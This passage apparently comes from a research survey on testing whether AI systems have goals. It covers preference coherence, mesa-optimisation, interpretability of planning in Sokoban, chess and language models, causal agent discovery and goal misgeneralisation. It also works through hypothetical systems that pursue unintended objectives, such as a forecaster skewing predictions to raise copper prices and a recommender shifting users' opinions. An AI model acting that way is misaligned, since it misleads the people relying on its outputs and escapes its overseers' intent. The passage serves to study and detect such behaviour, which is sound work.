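The second premise relies on the ordinary meaning of "goal-directed", which excludes the twitching robot. Someone could reject this premise and say that everything has goals, but then no test could find that a system has none. MacDermott and colleagues ruled out the same kind of trivial result by requiring the examiner to choose which variables a utility function may reward.

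Shah's conclusion leaves open whether advanced AI will have goals for other reasons. For example, developers often reward systems for results, and such training would discourage behaviour that keeps returning to the same state. Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that cares about outcomes has a reason to become more consistent if it can tell that its inconsistency prevents some of the outcomes it wants. This argument applies only to systems that already have preferences about outcomes, so it can't show that a predictor would acquire them.

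A restriction on outcomes gives the definition content again. The examiner has to fix a list of outcomes before seeing any choices, and describe each outcome without mentioning what the system did to reach it. The system's choices can then fail to fit any ranking. With three outcomes there are three pairs, and so 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice if the system always prefers one of each pair. Six of these fit a ranking and two are circular. With more outcomes, very few patterns fit:

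| Outcomes | Possible patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | 0.00001% |

Mazeika and colleagues' test meets this restriction because they wrote the 500 outcomes in advance. An examiner can therefore learn something about GPT-4o from its score of 92%, even though every system is coherent under some utility function over histories.

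Some systems might care about how a result comes about, just as some people refuse to lie whatever the consequences. A ranking of end results leaves such preferences out, so they may look like inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that absolute rules of this kind fit badly into utility functions because they would need infinite values.

Another remedy is to allow any utility function but count only those that explain the behaviour better than a mechanical description would. The reply to Shah favours this approach. It avoids a fixed list of outcomes, but it makes the definition a version of the behavioural one, with the simplicity comparison that Orseau and colleagues used.

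### Separating preferences from planning

So far, the examiner has treated a choice as direct evidence of a preference, but people often choose badly by their own standards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could learn both what an agent wants and how it falls short. They split an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy π:

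π = p(R)

The observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. A mouse that goes towards the cheese eight times in ten may want cheese and sometimes make mistakes. It may want to avoid cheese but have a planner that usually picks the worst action for that aim. Or it may want nothing, and have a planner that produces these movements whatever the reward function is.

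More observation doesn't help, because all three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. The observer also can't rely on simplicity to pick out the most sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour, including one that combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does. A realistic account of a person's wishes and errors is likely to be more complicated, because it has to specify which actions were errors. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those assumptions can't come from the behaviour alone.

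Inconsistent choices don't establish that a system has no goals, because they may come from consistent preferences and a poor planner. Consistent choices don't by themselves establish that it has goals either, because they can always be explained by a planner that produces them without any preferences. Examiners can reject that explanation as contrived, as most people would for a mouse, but they are then relying on a judgement about what a reasonable planner looks like.

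Separate evidence about what a system believes can narrow the possibilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a language model to make a decision and to give probabilities for the unknown facts involved. They then find the penalties for each kind of error that best explain its choices, given those probabilities. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the probability of a disease above 20%. At that threshold, 0.2 × the penalty for missing the disease equals 0.8 × the penalty for needless treatment, so the model acts as if missing the disease were four times as bad. If no set of penalties fits, the choices are inconsistent even after allowing for mistaken beliefs. The method assumes that the probabilities a model reports are the ones that influence its choices.

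### Strong goals in inconsistent systems

A system can also consistently pursue one thing while its other choices follow no pattern. For example, a model might pick "You receive $500,000" whenever it is offered and choose at random between every other pair of outcomes. In a list of 500 outcomes, that one appears in 499 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.4%. Even if the fitted utilities predicted the model's choice in all 499, its expected coherence score would rise only from 50% to 50.2%. An examiner who looked only at the score would miss this preference and conclude that the model has no goals.

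The coherence score averages over all the outcomes on the list, but how dangerous a goal is may depend on only a few of them. A chess champion, for example, may be inconsistent about food and holidays and still play every game to win. Examiners can look for an outcome that the system prefers in nearly every comparison, but they will find it only if it is on the list. A low score is therefore evidence that the system lacks orderly preferences across the whole list, but it is only weak evidence that the system lacks any particular goal.

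### Incoherence in the errors of capable models

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that intelligent entities tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, so that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this idea on the mistakes of AI models. It divides a model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

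Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. Suppose a model should set a dial to 0. If it sets the dial to 2 on every attempt, its average squared error is 4, all from bias. If it sets the dial to 2 half the time and −2 the other half, its average squared error is still 4, but all of it comes from variance because the average setting is correct. In the study, error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

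The researchers associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance with failures that resemble industrial accidents. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of model size varied between tasks, and in an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

These results are evidence that long tasks don't automatically make a model consistently pursue one wrong aim, but they are less informative about whether a model has goals. A model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake has high bias but need not want anything. If a model wants money, it might steal it in a different way each time. Its errors would show high variance if the researchers recorded the method and high bias if they recorded the bank balance.

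Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise even when the consistent part of the error hasn't shrunk. If bias² stays at 1 while variance rises from 1 to 9, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. The measure could miss a rare goal for a similar reason. If a harmful aim appeared in only one attempt out of a hundred, that attempt would add mostly to variance, however persistently the model pursued the aim during it.

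Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with ability. This seems to conflict with these results, but they asked short questions and combined 20 answers to each, which removes much of the random variation that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures. They also examined whether choices between different outcomes were consistent with each other, whereas error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at the same task. A model could therefore have an orderly ranking of 500 outcomes and still fail unpredictably on a long task.

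## Goals as an internal search for good options

The internal-search definition depends on how a system arrives at its actions and choices, unlike the behavioural and utility-coherence definitions, which depend only on the actions and choices themselves. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective it represents. Under this definition, a verdict that a system has no goals means that its network contains no such search.

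### What counts as an optimiser

A conventional chess program has every part the definition requires. Its space of options is the legal moves and the possible replies to them. Its objective is a formula that rates positions, for example by the pieces left and the safety of the king. The program scores each move by applying the formula to the positions the move could lead to, then plays the move with the best result. A programmer can point to the lines of code for each part, whereas an examiner of a trained network has to look for the parts among millions of numbers.

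A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do this. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to distinguish what a thing is for from what it pursues. They argue that image classifiers are generally like the bottle cap, because training shaped them to make few errors but they don't search for anything when they run.

Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score well. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. The network may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and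 either would get a perfect score in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network that searches for red things would skilfully navigate to the furniture instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect it to produce coherent objectives, some of which could be unsafe. They concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

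### Search and stored habits

Two robots make the same moves through a maze. One tries out routes on an internal map and takes the one that reaches the exit. The other follows a fixed list of turns that training found by trial and error. Only the first is an optimiser, because the search that produced the second robot's list ended when training did. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls such stored results cached optimisation and asks how much of it a collection of rules of thumb can hold.

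Moving a wall would show which robot was following the list. But a robot with a better rule, such as keeping its left hand on the wall, would also get through many altered mazes without searching. Success in new situations is therefore evidence of search, but not proof.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to predict when training will produce search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. If a network faces N situations that each need a different policy, the optimisation available for each situation is:

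(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total optimisation that training supplies, x is the amount of search the network does in each situation, and f(x) is the part of P needed to build that ability. Training divides the rest of P among all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Suppose adding one bit of search takes 50 bits of optimisation from training. With 10 situations, those 50 bits could instead add 5 bits of stored habit for each, which is better than one bit of search. With 1,000 situations, they would add only 0.05 bits for each, so search is better.

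The model leaves out a lot, but it suggests that search is more likely when tasks are varied. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely when training favours compact networks, and less likely when it favours quick answers. They argue that because people often search for good options, a network that learns to predict people may acquire machinery for search and reuse it for other purposes.

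### Planning in Sokoban

Finding a plan in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it, and the same limit applies to Arghal and colleagues' probes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets three conditions for planning: a system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

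Researchers tested a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning, and its designers gave it no model of what its moves would do. It processes the board several times before each move.

The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the player would later step onto the square, and from where. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with a blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still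 for five steps, its routes became more accurate, as they should if it was using the time to plan.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They altered the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random settings.

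| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely across random probes, so the gap for the box's route in layer 1 is weak evidence. The other gaps are large enough to show that the network uses these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from looking at individual levels.

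Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) added to that evidence in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found 59 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board, that hold the future paths of the player and the boxes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers could also change the network's next move in 86.3% of cases by altering the channels for box movements.

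The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase dead ends. When a box has two possible paths, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. When they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

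Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser. It clearly has options and a way of choosing between them. Its objective is harder to locate, because no part of the network separately rates finished plans. Instead, targets produce positive activation, walls produce negative activation, and the strength of a path serves as its score. Anyone who thinks a "represented objective" must be something an examiner could isolate and read might reject this case, but they would then have to explain why a system that builds, prunes and compares plans to reach targets has no goal.

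### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and an ordinary program explores where they lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the program. The network had learned to imitate the results of such explorations, so it could have been relying entirely on stored patterns.

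The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, made up of the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's second move and sometimes further moves. A probe could read the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy with random weights.

To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues patched in activations, one square at a time, from a version of each position with one altered detail, such as an extra pawn. Patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55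 on average. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the next move's square back to the first move's square. This connection is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

A search has to compare alternatives as well as look ahead along one line. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

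Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the move read out at a middle layer was the winning one, but the final output was different. On these puzzles, the network also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. Most of the winning lines involved giving up a piece, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

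An examiner who finds a search therefore still has to check whether its results affect the output. The examiner also can't dismiss a search because its results don't currently affect the output, since a modest change inside this network restored most of the winning moves.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the judgements of a strong chess program, and it played at close to grandmaster level without a separate program to explore possible moves. Researchers often describe such play as chess without search. The developers didn't program the system to search, but that doesn't rule out the network having learned to. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in design and strength, and so may also look ahead internally.

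### Planning ahead in language models

Language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether they also plan ahead, because a writer who doesn't think of the rhyme until the last word of a line may find that nothing fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if it represents a later word in advance and this representation influences the words leading up to it. A model that picks a rhyme only at the end of the line is improvising.

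In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line differently. When they added a representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, and usually wrote a sentence that suited it. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

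Later work found planning in other models, but less than probes alone would suggest. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both in rhymes and in answers to questions. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three model families they tested, but patching those activations had a real effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept attending to the earlier word they had to rhyme with.

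*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme representations at the end of a couplet's first line changed the rhyme in the second line in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. This may be compatible with Ma and Rui's result, since a model that looks back at the first line would respond to such a change. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* describes a simpler case of successful planning, in which a model writes "an" instead of "a" because it is about to write "accountant". Even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

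These experiments fit the internal-search definition only in part. "Rabbit" and "habit" are options, and the model selects one, but the researchers haven't identified an objective that scores them. Planning a word also doesn't imply wanting anything to happen in the world. Predicting rhyming verse accurately requires some planning of this kind, because the words leading up to a rhyme depend on it. An examiner who treated every planned word as a goal would therefore fail every good language model. To tell the harmless cases from the others, the examiner has to find out which options the search compares and what objective it uses to choose among them.

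### Blind spots of the internal-search definition

A system can pursue a goal through many separate rules without ever searching. Suppose a predictor has learned a thousand rules, each of which shifts its forecasts in a way that raises the price of copper. No step in the network compares options, and no part of it represents the price as an objective, yet its forecasts would push the price up as persistently as if it had planned to. Even a lookup table, which lists an output for every input, can never be an optimiser under this definition, whatever effects its outputs have.

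Even a network that searches may not have a separate part for it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting a distinct optimisation module that researchers could find. Hubinger and colleagues also treat humans as optimisers, but it is doubtful that any part of the brain stores a single objective for the rest to maximise. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task, and concludes that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

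Part of a goal may also lie in a system's surroundings. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse has learned to look for something yellow, and the yellow thing in its grid is cheese. Nothing in the mouse's head distinguishes cheese from a lemon, so an examiner has to look at the grid to learn that the mouse is a cheese-seeker. An examiner who looked only inside the head would still find a search, but a search is easier to miss when it takes place partly outside the network. In a chess engine like Leela, the surrounding program does the exploring, so a network that only reacted to the current position would still contribute to a search. A language model can likewise write a plan down and read it back later. *What's the plan?* calls this explicit planning and distinguishes it from implicit planning, which happens in the activations. An examiner who looked only at the activations could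 overlook explicit planning.

Finally, an objective may be in a part of the network that the examiner doesn't probe. The training reward in Sokoban deducts 0.1 for every step, so short routes are better, and the network tends to take them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a score that falls as a path gets longer, but found none in the path channels. The network favors short routes because paths grow at a limited speed, and the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first. This preference comes from the weights and the timing. Understanding this let the researchers make the network take the longer of two routes. An examiner who had probed only the activations might have concluded that the network was indifferent to length.

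### Multiple realisability and the raw-weights experiment

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more basic than probing in the wrong place. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if very different mechanisms can produce it, as clockwork and electronics can both keep time. If goals are multiply realisable, two networks could have the same goal but nothing recognisable in common inside. Learning what a goal looks like in one network would then give an examiner no reason to expect the same pattern in another.

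To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different bell-shaped distributions in each task. The groups were easy to separate, so every network could learn its task. The researchers then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in this way. They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job.

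That possibility is serious because raw weights are very hard to interpret. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a classifier that compares networks weight by weight can fail to match two that work identically. A thousand examples are few for training a classifier to ignore these differences in order. Researchers who look for plans and goals usually study activations instead, which they can match across networks by giving every network the same input.

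The result is also limited in what it could show. A network's weights determine its response to every input, so if two networks respond differently, their weights must differ. If a classifier can't tell two networks apart, either it has failed to find a signature that exists or the networks didn't differ in any relevant way. The second is possible because one straight line can sometimes separate both pairs of groups, and a network that learned such a line would have solved both tasks.

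The tasks are a weak substitute for goals. A network that sorts points has no options to compare and no outcome to bring about, so Hubinger and colleagues would class it with the bottle cap. The experiment tested whether a classifier could identify what a network had been trained on, not whether the network searches for anything.

The Sokoban results count against the strong claim that goals have no recognisable internal form. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, path-extending weights and competition between paths in four more networks they trained separately. But all of these networks had the same design and played the same game, so the results don't show that a network of another kind would plan similarly. The chess network, for instance, keeps information about a future move on the square where the piece will land, and passes it back through connections that the Sokoban networks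 don't have. Researchers found each of these mechanisms because they knew the rules of the game and could guess what a plan would have to contain. An examiner who doesn't know what a predictor might want can't make such guesses, so failing to find search in a predictor is much weaker evidence that there is none than the same failure would be in a chess network.

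## Goals as adaptation to changed consequences

Under the causal-intervention definition of Kenton and colleagues, an examiner tests for goals by changing the effects of a system's actions and seeing whether its policy adapts, so the examiner doesn't have to recognise anything inside the network. A no-goals verdict then means that the system would act as before, however those effects were changed.

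Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to maximize profit, and if its customers became more sensitive to price, it would choose a different one. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The icy-grid mouse

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse has to choose without seeing where the cheese is, and its chances of getting it are:

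right: p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese will go right, but so will a mouse that goes right out of habit. To tell them apart, the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse now gets cheese 30% of the time if it goes right and 70% of the time if it goes left. After giving the mouse time to learn this, the experimenter checks whether it has switched to going left.

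Changing the ice also works. If p falls to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9, the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, so it should go left to reach the right. If both numbers change, going right is best again. If a mouse adapted to all these changes, its behavior would be hard to explain as habit.

A smaller change might reveal nothing. If q falls only to 0.6, going right still yields cheese 55% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will keep going right. A failure to adapt is therefore evidence against having a goal only if the change made a different action better for that goal. An examiner needs some idea of what a system might want in order to choose such a change.

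### Mechanism variables and terminal edges

Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal graph into object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables describe what happens in one trial, such as the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the mouse's position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for its choice.

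Most mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, moving the cheese doesn't make the ice more slippery. An agent's policy is an exception, because it responds to the mechanisms that determine what its actions achieve. The graph for the mouse therefore has arrows from both p and q to the policy.

The mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets cheese. To separate what an agent wants from what it uses as a means, Kenton and colleagues define terminal edges ("edge" is another word for an arrow in a graph). An edge from an outcome's mechanism to a policy is terminal if it passes two tests:

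- The policy still responds to the outcome's mechanism when the experimenter cuts off the outcome's further effects.
- The policy stops responding when the experimenter cuts off the effects of the system's own action.

The edge from the cheese's mechanism passes both tests. It passes the first because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model to cut off. It passes the second because, if the experimenter makes the mouse land on a random side whatever it chooses, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese usually is. The edge from the ice fails the first test because, if the mouse gets cheese equally often on both sides, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

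### The discovery algorithm

Kenton and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure for finding agents:

1. List the object-level variables and give each one a mechanism variable.
2. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
3. Apply the two tests to each arrow between mechanisms and mark the terminal edges.
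4. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

If there are no terminal edges, the algorithm reports that there are no agents. Reaching that result takes much more work than finding an agent. The experimenter can draw an arrow after seeing a single response, but can rule one out only after trying every combination of settings of the other variables. Twenty other variables with two values each have more than a million combinations. Everitt, who worked on the paper, wrote in the discussion of it that its main value is conceptual. An experiment that someone could run in principle makes claims about agents precise, even if nobody can run it in practice.

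The procedure can also reveal influence that an ordinary causal graph doesn't show. Researchers had proposed a content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. It seemed to have no reason to change those opinions, because its score didn't depend on what users thought afterwards. But developers would normally build such a model from records of past clicks, which already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, under this reading of the design, the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way.

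### Learning about the change

A system can adapt only to changes that it can learn about. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse can't adapt, even if it wants cheese. To test whether the mouse has a goal, the experimenter must make the change last for many trials, so that the mouse can learn from experience, and measure its policy once it has stopped changing.

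This condition can decide whether a predictor counts as having goals. Developers usually freeze a network's weights after training, so later experience doesn't change them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it may be. If being frozen were enough to rule out goals, we could conclude without testing that no frozen predictor has them.

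However, a network with frozen weights can respond to information in its input. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and call this contextual adaptation. For example, a language model adjusts its answers to the conversation so far. An examiner can therefore use the input to describe a change and see whether the model's answers change.

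Suppose examiners suspect that a predictor skews its forecasts to raise the price of copper. They ask it for the probability of a strike at a copper mine, using two versions of the question that differ in who will act on the answer. In the first, traders will buy copper if a strike looks likely, which will raise the price. In the second, a government will sell copper from its reserves if a strike looks likely, which will lower the price. A predictor whose goal is a high price has a reason to give a higher probability in the first version than in the second.

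The examiners have to choose a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on the change. If they asked whether the price will rise, even a predictor with no goals should give different answers, because traders' and governments' reactions affect the price. They can also apply the second test for terminal edges by adding that nobody will see the forecast. If the two answers still differ by as much, the predictor isn't changing its answers to influence the price.

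Identical answers are evidence against the goal only if the predictor has understood the descriptions. In *CausaLab* (2026), language models had to predict measurements in a simulated laboratory with randomly generated causes and effects. In a version with six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 got 92% of the tasks right but scored 0.471 out of 1 for identifying which variables affected which. A model can therefore predict well without working out what would happen if something changed. Examiners can reduce this problem by stating the effects and then asking the predictor what a high forecast would do to the price. If it answers wrongly, its failure to adapt is weak evidence about its goals.

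Adaptation can also be slow. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that evolves warmer fur. A network that doesn't adapt within a single answer might still adapt over a long conversation, or when developers next train it. Anyone who concludes that a system has no goals therefore has to specify how long it had to adapt.

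### Goals that coincide in training

Interventions are most useful when two goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end.

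In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' calculation to distinguish this from a loss of ability on a small grid. An agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when it started from a new place had a probability of 0.07.

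Moving the coin ruled out one goal, but the agent might still have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so the researchers made that wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Much as in the first test for a terminal edge, it kept pursuing keys that had lost their further effects.

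*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later explained when to expect such results. It uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals are indistinguishable in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment can lead to goal misgeneralisation. More varied training helps, and Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

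*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises its average score, but not when training minimises its worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best possible score in any environment. An agent that fails only in rare environments can still have a good average score, but its worst-case regret will be high. In grid worlds, existing methods for reducing regret made agents more resistant to learning the wrong goal, but didn't always find the ideal policy.

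An examiner can use the same idea by finding things that always occurred together in training, then testing the system where they occur separately. But these experiments only partly fit Kenton and colleagues' definition. Langosco and colleagues changed where the coin was, but running right still moved the character right. To test whether the agent had the goal of reaching the right-hand side, they could have swapped the controls for left and right, but an agent with frozen weights and no memory could not have learned of the swap.

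### Changing the environment and changing activations

Activation patching and similar methods also intervene, but they change the network rather than the world. Bush and colleagues showed that a Sokoban network's plans influenced its moves by altering its activations, which made it take a longer route. They didn't test how it would respond if its moves had different effects. An examiner who edited the maze robot's stored list of turns would learn that the list controls its movements, but not whether the robot would adapt in order to reach the exit.

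Changing the environment can show that a system adapts, but not how. Examiners are also limited to changes that they can make, simulate or describe convincingly. If they could find where a network represents the effects of its answers, they could alter that representation and see whether the answers change, without needing a convincing scenario. They would first have to establish that they had found the right representation.

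The CoinRun agents show that internal evidence can mislead. Each agent had a part called the critic, which estimated future reward and guided training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and that seeing the coin made no noticeable difference to them. An examiner who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to be at the wall, but the permeable wall showed that the agent's moves followed a different rule.

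### The labelling objection

MacDermott and colleagues, who developed MEG, object that the discovery algorithm can give two different verdicts on the same causal model. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, also helped to design that algorithm.

Their example is a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. A modeller can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary observation. The mouse then has one unchanging policy, "go to the side with the cheese", and the algorithm finds no agent. Another modeller can label the cheese's position as a mechanism, because it determines which movement leads to cheese. The mouse's policy then changes between "go left" and "go right" depending on where the cheese is. Because this policy responds to a mechanism, the algorithm finds an agent, although nothing about the mouse has changed. MEG avoids the problem because it doesn't use mechanism variables.

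The same choice arises for the predictor of strikes. We can treat the description of the traders as part of the question, in which case the predictor has one fixed policy for answering questions, or as information about a changed mechanism, in which case different answers are evidence of adaptation.

The best reply is in an appendix to *Discovering Agents* that Everitt later said Kenton and colleagues should have emphasised more. There, whatever happens anew in each trial is object-level, and whatever stays the same across trials is a mechanism. The cheese's position in a particular trial is therefore object-level, while the 0.9 probability that it is on the right is a mechanism. Suppose a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The odds affect the gambler's winnings in the first round, and those winnings affect the policy for the second. If a modeller leaves the first round out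 of the graph, an arrow from the odds to the policy remains. This arrow between mechanisms summarises ordinary learning over time.

This reply works well for systems that learn over many trials. Roman Leventov pointed out in the discussion of the paper that people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event. A language model can likewise adapt to one sentence in its input. The examiner must then decide whether a trial is one question or a whole conversation, and repetition alone doesn't settle that. When the aim is to rule out goals, choosing labels under which the system can adapt is safer, because the alternative labels would imply that every network with frozen weights lacks goals before any test is run.

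Verdicts also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory makes a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the graph, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. Kenton expected simplifying a graph to change which variables count as decisions more often than it changes whether there is any agent, but had no results to confirm this.

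### Assumptions of the theorem

Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithm correctly identifies all the agents, decisions and utilities in a model if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and separate agents don't share a utility | The algorithm misses an agent or merges two into one |
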